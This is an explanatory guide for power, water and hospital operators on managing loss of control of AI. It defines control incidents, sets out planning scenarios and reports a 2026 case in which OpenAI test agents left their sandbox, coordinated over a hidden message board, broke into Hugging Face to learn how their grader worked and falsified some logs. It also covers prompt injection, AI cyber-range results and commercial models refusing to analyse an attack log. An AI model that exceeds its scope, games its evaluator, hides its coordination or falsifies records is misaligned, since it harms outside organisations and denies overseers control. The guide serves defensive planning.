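# How critical infrastructure operators can manage the risk of losing control of advanced AI

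## What does loss of control of AI mean for an organisation that runs power, water or hospitals?

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, drinking water, hospitals and payments. An operator is the organisation that runs such a service. It may be a listed company, a city department or a hospital trust, and it rarely builds the AI it uses. A developer is the company that builds an AI model. Often a separate vendor puts the model into a product that the operator can buy.

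Operators run two kinds of computing. Office IT handles mail, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers, valves and a hospital's ventilation. An error in OT can injure people directly. For that reason, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, uses "safety" to mean only physical safety, not information security.

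Infrastructure operators have used AI for years, mostly for statistical forecasting and detecting odd readings. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a workshop report on AI in critical infrastructure that generative AI has added newer uses, including software that takes actions in response to a user's prompt. How much an AI system can affect a plant depends largely on which of three roles it has, and a waterworks can illustrate all three.

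AI's most limited role is to advise staff. For example, a model analyses months of vibration data from a pumping station and predicts that a bearing will soon fail, and an engineer decides whether to take the pump out of service.

One step up, AI optimises set points, the target values that a controller is set to maintain, such as the pressure in a water main. For example, a model might lower the night-time pressure target in one district to save electricity. Engineers fix the range of allowed targets, but the controller carries out each change within that range without anyone approving it.

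In the third role, the system is an AI agent, which pursues a goal by taking actions through tools with little step-by-step human direction. An agent told to keep the maintenance backlog short could read the bearing forecast, order the part, rebook the crew and, if someone has connected it to the pump controls, switch the station to its standby pump. In late 2025, CISA still described agents and language models as being mainly in business networks, with predictive models closer to the machinery, but that separation ends if someone connects an agent to the machinery.

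### What counts as losing control

Engineers already use "loss of control" in other senses. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in nuclear work it can mean that a radioactive source is missing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed such uses to find a definition that AI policy could borrow. They found none that fitted, and no agreed definition in the AI literature.

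The strictest of the main definitions is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It defines loss of control as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition said "no clear path to regaining control", which Stix and colleagues criticised for leaving unclear whether a very difficult recovery counted, and the new wording includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential cases. If a hospital's AI pharmacy agent locked out the staff for a weekend, that would be a serious emergency but would fall far short of the definition.

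The wording of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) sets a much lower threshold for loss of control. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to be permanent. Read literally, that includes a case Stix and colleagues cite, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, since the code lists loss of control among "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. That is a sound reading of the code, but it means the term leaves out most of what could go wrong at a single plant.

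American agencies took a different approach in October 2026. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US standards institute wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), sets out ten voluntary practices and defines an "SI control incident". In such an incident, one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that set the bounds of the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An event can meet this definition even if it causes no lasting harm, affects no outsiders and people regain control within a minute. A near-miss is an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but stopped short of one.

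In that definition, "operator" means whoever runs the agent, which may be an AI laboratory testing a model. A utility or hospital is the operator only when it runs an agent itself. The definition also covers only agents, so it excludes a set-point optimiser that slowly drifts into unsafe pressures, however much damage results.

The most useful definition for an operator's planning lies between these extremes. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits set for it and people cannot readily stop or reverse what it does. A control incident is a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaches limits set by the people running it. Many control incidents will end before they become a loss of control, and operators have good reason to record those too.

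An operator can also lose control without a breach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. CISA lists a similar risk, that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without the AI gaining any. In a plant, controlling the AI is therefore different from controlling the service. An operator can switch off a misbehaving system and find that nobody on shift knows how to balance the network without it.

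None of the three main texts places a duty on infrastructure operators. The international report is descriptive and contains no recommendations. The EU code, as CSET explained, is a voluntary tool to help AI developers with compliance. The American practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though NIST says they may also apply to those that deploy agents.

### Why the American documents say "super intelligence"

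SI in the American definition stands for "super intelligence", which is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence and not a more powerful class of machine. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies to agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The stated reason for the change is that the older term now understates what the technology can do.

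The order defines SI as artificial intelligence is defined in existing law, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. CISA's 2025 guidance for OT uses the same definition for AI, so "AI" in the older American documents and "SI" in the newer ones mean the same thing. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also found existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, noted that this could change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In early December, Giella still gave the statutory meaning and found agencies using both terms, sometimes on the same page. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. A compliance officer who reads "SI agent" in that sense will wrongly conclude that the practices don't apply to the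 software in the maintenance department.

### How bad, and how hard to stop

Because the definitions differ so widely, Stix and colleagues proposed treating loss of control as a matter of degree, measured by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from doing more and halting the process it has already started. Halting the process is clearly harder with physical plant, because a tank that an agent has started filling keeps filling after the agent is cut off.

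These axes define three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. Under this scheme, only the bounded and strict degrees count as loss of control proper.

To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which had enough detail for a cost estimate. They classed eight of those 12 as bounded and four as strict, and two of the 12 involved disruption to critical infrastructure. In one bounded scenario, taken from Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow.

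The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is set at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. The authors adjusted this figure for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event from $1 billion upwards. Operators should be wary of using it, because the same assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, a much closer comparison for a power or water company. The plotted scenarios start at around $30 billion, so the surveyed literature has almost nothing concrete on the scale of one hospital or one town's water. The authors also lacked separate figures for persistence and used the same cost estimate on both axes, so the graph cannot show two kinds of event that matter in a control room: those that are small but very hard to stop, and those that are huge but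 over in a minute. The authors call their boundaries inexact, but the three categories are still useful for sorting cases.

Their advice is for policymakers. Which degrees an operator can influence follows from what it owns:

- Deviations in its own systems are almost wholly its business. It decides what the AI may touch, who watches it and how staff take over. Some contained deviations may also be early warnings of worse, as Stix and colleagues point out.
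- Over bounded loss of control it has partial influence. It can keep a local deviation from growing, and it can shorten the harm by being able to run without the affected system. It cannot recall a model that is misbehaving at a thousand other sites.
- Strict loss of control lies beyond any single operator. The most it can do is avoid offering its own equipment as one of the routes.

An event that counts as a "deviation" at the national level can still kill patients or ruin a small utility, so operators should not base their priorities on how mild the word sounds.

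### Malfunction, attack and injected instructions

People most often confuse loss of control with ordinary malfunction. A model may malfunction because conditions have drifted away from its training data or because a sensor is faulty. It then does its assigned job badly, but within its limits, and someone corrects or disconnects it. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop the result, whatever caused it. The international report discusses reliability failures separately from loss of control, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Stix and colleagues hold, however, that a malfunction alone can trigger loss of control, as can misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

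NIST explains that a control incident originates in the AI system itself, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by the threat to computers or the data on them. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone directing it. A control incident can also involve no hacking, and the agencies' examples include agents manipulating physical actuators or making unauthorised payments.

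Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker plants text in something an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system treats the text as an instruction. NIST regards the resulting actions as instructed, because an adversary directed them, and so does not accept injection as the primary cause of a control incident. It treats a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. In the release that accompanied the practices, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. An injected agent fits that description, so two people in one company could classify the same incident differently, one following NIST and the other NSA.

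Suppose a command from the account of a waterworks' AI agent closes a valve on the water main that feeds a hospital. We can classify four possible causes under the formal American definition of loss of control as follows.

| Cause | What happened | Control incident? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A faulty meter reported a burst main and the agent followed its instructions for bursts | No, the action was instructed | Other meters, calibration records |
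| Cyberattack directed by people | An intruder used the agent's stolen credentials | No, the agent did nothing | Login and network logs |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in a contractor's report told the agent to close the valve | No, an adversary gave the instruction | Everything the agent had read |
| Uninstructed action | Told to reduce leakage, the agent closed a valve it had orders to leave alone | Yes | The agent's instructions and full action log, with the other causes ruled out |

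All four look the same on the control-room screen, which shows a valid command from a valid account and a closed valve. The formal definition requires that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, and nobody can establish that at 02:45. Much of the evidence may sit with the vendor or the developer. Even with the logs, CISA warns, the difficulty of understanding a model's decisions makes errors hard to diagnose and can lengthen recovery. False alarms from AI can also distract the people trying to work out what happened.

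Unclear responsibilities within a company can make it harder to identify the cause of an incident. Participants in CSET's workshop found it unclear who in a company is responsible for AI risk (one spoke of a "hot potato") and how guidance on AI safety fits with guidance on security. If a valve closes and cuts off a hospital's water, the engineering team may therefore assume a hack while the security team assumes a bug. An operator's first steps should depend on the effect, in this case the loss of water, and should work whatever the cause. Disconnecting the AI agent, for example, would not stop an intruder who holds other passwords. The operator needs to identify the cause later, to report the incident and prevent it from happening the same way again.

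### AI the operator uses, and AI that others run

CSET divides the risk to infrastructure into AI deployed inside it, which can fail or prove vulnerable, and AI that people use maliciously against it. The American definition of 2026 also covers an agent that compromises an outside party's systems without being told to. A utility could be that outside party even if it has never bought any AI. The second risk is therefore better described as AI run by others, whether or not a person is directing it.

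An operator has much more power over the AI it uses than over AI that others run. It can decide which connections and authorisations the systems it uses get, and Stix and colleagues base their recommendations on those choices. It cannot switch off AI that others run or see the logs, and may not even know which company to call. It must then rely on its own defences, its ability to keep the service going, and whatever warning the responsible party chooses to give. The American practices include notifying affected parties, but they are voluntary.

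An operator may use AI that a supplier in effect runs. For example, a controller or security tool may contain a model that the supplier updates remotely. An inventory that lists only the AI projects the operator started will miss these products.

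## Has an AI system already acted outside human control, and could one reach industrial equipment?

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had not told the agents to attack any outside company and did not know they were doing so. Hugging Face does not operate industrial equipment, but a utility or hospital would be in much the same position if another organization's agents got into its network.

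### What Hugging Face knew, and when

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first alarm came from the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine ones. The company lists faster alerting among its repairs, with serious alerts now reaching a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, so weekend alerts had presumably been taking longer.

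The damage was limited. The agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with OpenAI's test, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also took passwords and some internal data, and OpenAI later acknowledged in its technical report that they had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and software its users download, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace many more credentials than those it knew the agents had touched.

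To work out what had happened, staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first gave it to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

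Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement and recognised that AI agents were behind it, but it did not know whose agents they were. It wrongly suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The table compares the two companies' accounts.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
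|---|---|---|
| 11 | Agents enter its production systems | Testing continues |
| 13 | Locks the agents out | Testing continues |
| 16 | Publishes its account, source unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about odd activity in its research systems |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and informs the company |
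| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in twelve days after they reached the open internet on 8 July. By then, Hugging Face had shut them out for a week. Staff linked the two investigations only when they compared records. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry, but that alone had not confirmed the link.

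OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar behaviour in an earlier run of the same test, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. OpenAI was the only party that could have warned Hugging Face, but it gave no warning. It accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

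### What the outside investigation found

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave each other messages and used it as an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cyber safeguards reduced for the test.

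Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They looked for a way to fool the automatic grader, which they believed would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats. The researchers concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI was not using a grader that read those records. Hugging Face had inferred from its own logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, which shows that a victim can misjudge an agent's goal even after recovering thousands of its actions.

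The agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness. The researchers found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Some may have taken assignments from other agents as instructions, but no person had ordered those assignments.

Most of the agents had already stopped when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some unexpected outside process killed them. Because activity had fallen a good deal before the lock-out, a defender who judged its containment by how quickly the attack died away would have overestimated how well it worked. Some of the agents still running took the loss of access for a temporary fault and decided to wait.

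These numbers are more reliable than the account of motives. The researchers traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and estimated that their data covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant traffic. But they had six days on site to interpret the material, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, and every falsification the researchers detected was a small trial.

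OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The researchers had no access to the main model and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how far the intrusion went, how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last of these omissions is the most serious for an infrastructure operator. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that OpenAI, which built the model, chose both the investigators and what they saw. The researchers themselves considered the arrangement a good precedent, and OpenAI did not have to invite them.

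*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers saw this as the first real-world case of loss of control. The incident fits the American definition of a control incident, which the agencies published three months later. It falls far short of the strict definition in the international report, because people regained control. It is a mild case under the working definition used here, which is that people cannot readily stop or reverse what the system does. OpenAI halted the test soon after the alert of 19 July, but it took until 23 July to shut down the workloads using that family of models, and it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Meanwhile, a different research model had picked up access material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights.

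### Other cases have also come from testing and internal use

An OpenAI staff member told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment that had escaped its restricted environment. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed one of its researchers.

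The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published a follow-up on why the model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that victims get from a source they trust. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. This matters to operators because an attack on a supplier's software could reach a waterworks that uses no AI and that no agent has ever encountered.

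These cases all occurred in an unusual setting, where developers and testers were running very capable models and had detailed logs to examine afterwards. Several involved hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. The cases show that agents can act against outsiders without being told to, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often an agent that schedules maintenance at a utility would do anything similar.

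### From an office network to a pump

To harm a plant from outside, an agent would have to get through the operator's office network, cross into the operational technology and know how to cause damage there. Researchers have measured the first ability most directly.

AISI tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run without human help. The range simulates a corporate network with stronger security controls than the small company network that a model first beat in April, and AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).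 GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its attempts.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave them extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show how often they would succeed against a real power company.

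These conditions give operators only limited reassurance, though. Safeguards protect against a model only while its developer controls it. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, models that anyone can run without safeguards would reach this level during 2027, although AISI has cautioned that the gap may not hold for the latest jumps in ability. Hugging Face had active defenders, but the agents were still in its systems for about two days, several times as long as the quickest successful run on Zero Energy.

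Tests of single models may also understate what a group can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, yet agents running on it took part in the July attack, sometimes using access that other agents had posted on the message board. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

Whether an agent can cross from office IT into OT depends at least as much on the operator's network as on the model. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems used in nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically cut critical systems off from the internet, whereas OpenAI's test environment kept a connection for downloading software. The July incident is therefore not evidence that an agent can cross a physical gap, but many operators have no such gap. Since at least March 2026, a group that CISA and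 its partners believe is linked to Iran has reached controllers in American water systems, energy and government facilities, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The attackers were people, but an agent looking for a way in would find the same controllers, which were reachable from outside without exploiting any software flaw.

On this view, the main remaining barrier is knowledge of the industrial process, and AI models are acquiring some of it. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the model received information about a possible target and had to plan a complete attack that would achieve a set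 objective.

Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also placed at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American one reached 5.2%. Frenos used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said better tools could have raised the scores.

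These figures show that some models can produce industrial attack plans that specialists accept, but they do not show that a model could damage a plant. The models did not carry out their plans, and they received target information that an intruder would first have to gather. Sabin does not report how Frenos decided that a plan had succeeded. Frenos also withheld the models' names, so an operator cannot check whether the model in its maintenance software scored 90% or 5%.

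AISI also has an industrial range, which simulates a seven-step attack on a control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of that range and a 32-step corporate one, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily as the computing power available for each attempt was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails with little computing power may get further with more. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* has since reported that a newer version of Mythos cleared all of AISI's attack simulations, which appears to include the industrial one. However, that simulation had no defenders, and none of these tests involved working industrial equipment.

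An agent might disrupt a plant unintentionally, without working out how the process runs. Forlini notes that most of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed. The agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, which an employee who worked on the company's technical account took as a sign of caution. A failed attempt on a cloud platform usually does no harm, but Sabin points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an unsuccessful attack could interrupt a service. On a network of old controllers, thousands of failures like those at Hugging Face could have caused a serious disturbance.

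### Attacks that people direct

Criminals and other attackers already use AI agents against infrastructure organisations. On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert on "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It does not give a number, name the victims or mention whether any attacker reached OT. Dragos, an industrial security company, refers to a separate AI-assisted intrusion into a Mexican water utility.

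CISA found that the frameworks let attackers work faster, hit more organisations and try more routes into each, but do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. Most of the defensive steps in the alert are therefore familiar. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from July, when the agents quickly replaced failed approaches and left defenders far more evidence to interpret.

None of this is evidence of loss of control. In the incidents that CISA describes, people chose to attack and used agents to do it. The agents broke the victims' rules but, as far as anyone has reported, not those of the people running them, and the American definition excludes actions that an adversary directs. Counting such attacks as control incidents would exaggerate how often AI acts without instructions. The attacks do show how fast an attacking agent can move, and an operator's defences have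 to cope with that speed whether or not a person is directing the agent. During an attack, the operator may not be able to tell whether anyone is, as happened at Hugging Face.

None of these accounts documents an infrastructure operator's own agent breaching its limits, whether in a power company, waterworks, hospital or payment system. That is only weakly reassuring, because an operator could easily have recorded such an event as a software fault or a hack, and the Californian and New York disclosure laws that Booth describes apply to large AI companies and cover only potential catastrophes. Agents are also still new in these sectors, so incidents have had little time to occur.

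## Which loss-of-control scenarios should an operator plan for?

Operators have to plan for loss of control using scenarios, rather than the past cases they can use for storms and burst mains. Few published scenarios suit them. Those that Apollo Research compared involve damage far beyond a single plant.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from national security planning, which is to name a threat, describe a plausible situation in which it arises, ask how the authorities would detect it and respond, and then look for gaps. But the paper is written for the US federal government, and its loss-of-control scenario starts inside an AI company whose newest model has sped up AI research tenfold, so a shift supervisor at a waterworks needs different details.

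No standard fixes what those details are. The following list is inferred from what a shift would have to decide:

- Starting state: which AI systems connect to what, who is on duty, and what is already out of service.
- Trigger: the event that sets things going.
- Path: each system, account and connection through which the trouble spreads.
- Physical effect: what happens to the water, the current or the patients.
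- Time to harm: how long after the trigger people begin to suffer.
- Who can intervene: the jobs, inside and outside the organisation, whose holders could stop it.
- Ending: what has to be true before anyone can declare the event over.

It is easy to leave timing and outcomes out of a scenario. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's science agency CSIRO, describes a transmission company whose AI assistant helps staff diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts one of the documents the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks routine. A tired operator accepts it, neighbouring parts of the grid come under strain, and other tools reuse the same wrong information. The sequence is convincing, but it doesn't include how long each step takes or how the incident ends, so a control room could not use it to check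 whether its staff would react in time.

The plants and durations in the five scenarios below are illustrative. An operator would replace them with its own.

### An agent the operator deployed exceeds its task

In the earlier waterworks case, an agent trying to cut leakage closes a hospital's valve against orders. The agent can open and close valves between districts, and one person is on shift. Most of the leakage that night is on the hospital's main, so the agent cannot reach its target by permitted means. Its account can close the valve because the ban is written in its instructions but not enforced by the controller.

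Pressure at the hospital drops immediately, but a tank holds four hours' supply, so patients are at risk only after that. The person on shift can reopen the valve remotely, or send a crew to do it by hand if the agent keeps closing it. The event ends when staff have withdrawn the agent's access, restored the pressure, and reviewed every other command the agent issued that night.

The July attack on Hugging Face supports the idea that an impossible task could trigger this scenario, since many of the agents in that attack also had impossible tasks. But that was a hacking test, nobody has shown that a leakage agent would behave the same way, and everything about the waterworks is inferred.

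*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers, describes a case closer to daily work. The briefing is based on research by Tim Roxey, a former security chief at the North American grid reliability body NERC, with a group of equipment suppliers, and is not an official ISA position. In the case, a charging station for electric cars draws too much power and overloads one feeder, the line that supplies a local area. The case's title, which refers to "prosumers" disrupting the grid, suggests a much larger event in which thousands of home batteries and solar panels bring down a region.

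In this fictional case, an employee, Jim, had set the station's limit on the advice of an AI assistant, which relied on a faulty machine-learning forecast. Jim learned of the failure from a meeting invitation and found the likely cause in the activity log. He then reduced the station's load while a colleague restored the feeder. The response team concluded that a system outside the main grid controls had been making decisions that affected the grid. They also concluded that linking that system to the main controls, with automatic checks against live data, could have prevented the failure.

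This case was not a loss of control, because Jim took the assistant's bad advice and later corrected the mistake. But according to the briefing, the assistant could have set the limits itself. An operator can therefore run the case twice, once with Jim setting the limits and once with the assistant setting them, and compare how long each takes to correct.

### An uncontrolled agent from elsewhere enters the network

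A regional power distributor uses no AI agents, but a contractor maintains its substation equipment over a remote connection. Agents that have escaped from a test at an AI company break into the contractor's systems and find the password for that connection. They spend several hours in the distributor's office network, reach an engineer's computer, and from there start sending commands to the substations. They do not understand the equipment, and their commands crash several controllers. Control room staff can no longer monitor or switch six substations.

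Customers keep their power until the next ordinary fault, which might come in ten minutes or the following week. They then have to wait for a crew to drive out. Only the distributor can cut the remote connection. It should not count on a warning, since OpenAI took a week to tell Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it.

Published evidence supports the first half of this path better than the second. Agents have entered an outside company's network without being instructed to, and Sabin reported tests in which some models wrote workable plans for attacking industrial systems. The crossing into the substations and the crash are inferred.

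The end of an incident is difficult to establish. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates containment, which stops an AI system from doing more, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. It argues that defenders must finish neutralisation before they relax containment, because a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again. The distributor would therefore have to rebuild the affected computers and replace every password the agents could have read before letting the contractor back in. Crews may have to operate the substations on site for weeks.

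### A shared model or supplier fails, or someone shuts it down

A hospital buys one product that assigns beds and another that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations. The products come from different vendors, and the hospital does not know that both run on the same developer's model. The developer then withdraws the model because copies of it are acting outside human control elsewhere. Both products stop working, even though nobody has broken into the hospital and nothing there has misbehaved.

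Pharmacists start checking prescriptions by hand and fall behind within the hour. By evening the emergency department is full, and staff are increasingly likely to miss a dangerous combination of drugs. The hospital can call in more staff and postpone operations, but it cannot restore the model. It also cannot send patients to the neighbouring hospital, because that hospital bought the same products. The event ends when the model is available again, or when the vendors switch to another model and the hospital has tested it.

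In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one fault disables several systems or organisations at once because they share a component, model or supplier. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise in the AI supply chain can create this kind of risk across otherwise unconnected organisations. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that a handful of private companies dominate AI investment and that several large cloud outages have already shown the danger of such concentration.

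The emergency shutdown scenario has less evidence behind it. Researchers have proposed such shutdowns, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists emergency limits on computing and splitting up national networks among the responses to a serious incident. Governments have also begun to prepare. China issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The hospital example is inferred from these proposals.

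Planners should also include a scenario in which the model stays on after a faulty update and gives wrong answers everywhere at once. This is harder to handle than an outage because the screens look normal and staff have no obvious moment to start working by hand.

### Staff can no longer run the service without the AI

For three years an AI system has planned and carried out the switching in a grid control room. The engineers who used to do it have retired, and the company has removed part of the old control panel to save on upkeep. Then staff notice that the system is running some lines too close to their limits, and they want to turn it off.

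Nobody on shift has ever balanced this grid without the AI system, and the written procedures describe lines that the company has since rebuilt. If staff switch the system off, they may overload a line within minutes and black out part of the city, but if they leave it on, a line may fail on the next hot day. A few retired engineers and the control room of a neighbouring grid could help. The managers who approved the savings years earlier could have prevented the problem cheaply. In the best case, staff reduce the load on the worst lines, leave the system running for now, and take back control district by district over several months.

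The ISA briefing repeats a fictional story that begins the same way. Grid operators find AI tools helpful, come to depend on them, and finally let them control the breakers because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error. Each step is sensible, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats the result as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people become so dependent that they lose the skills or the collective will to switch AI off. Pendleton and colleagues likewise expect AI to displace workers and leave people fewer chances to step in. None of these sources measures how quickly a control room's skills fade, so the three years are a guess.

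### Several infrastructures fail together

During a heatwave, one region's power distributor, water company, hospital and mobile network are all near capacity. Each sized its reserve on the assumption that the others would keep working. Any of the earlier scenarios could then cut the power. A government could also cause the outage by disconnecting data centres and networks to contain an AI system elsewhere.

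The batteries at the mobile masts run down after a few hours, and repair crews lose contact with their control rooms. The water tanks empty in about a day because the pumps have no power. The hospital's generators have fuel for two days, but ordering more requires working phones and payments. No operator can end these failures alone, so a regional emergency authority has to decide who gets fuel and in what order services restart. Each operator contributes mainly by making its own reserve last.

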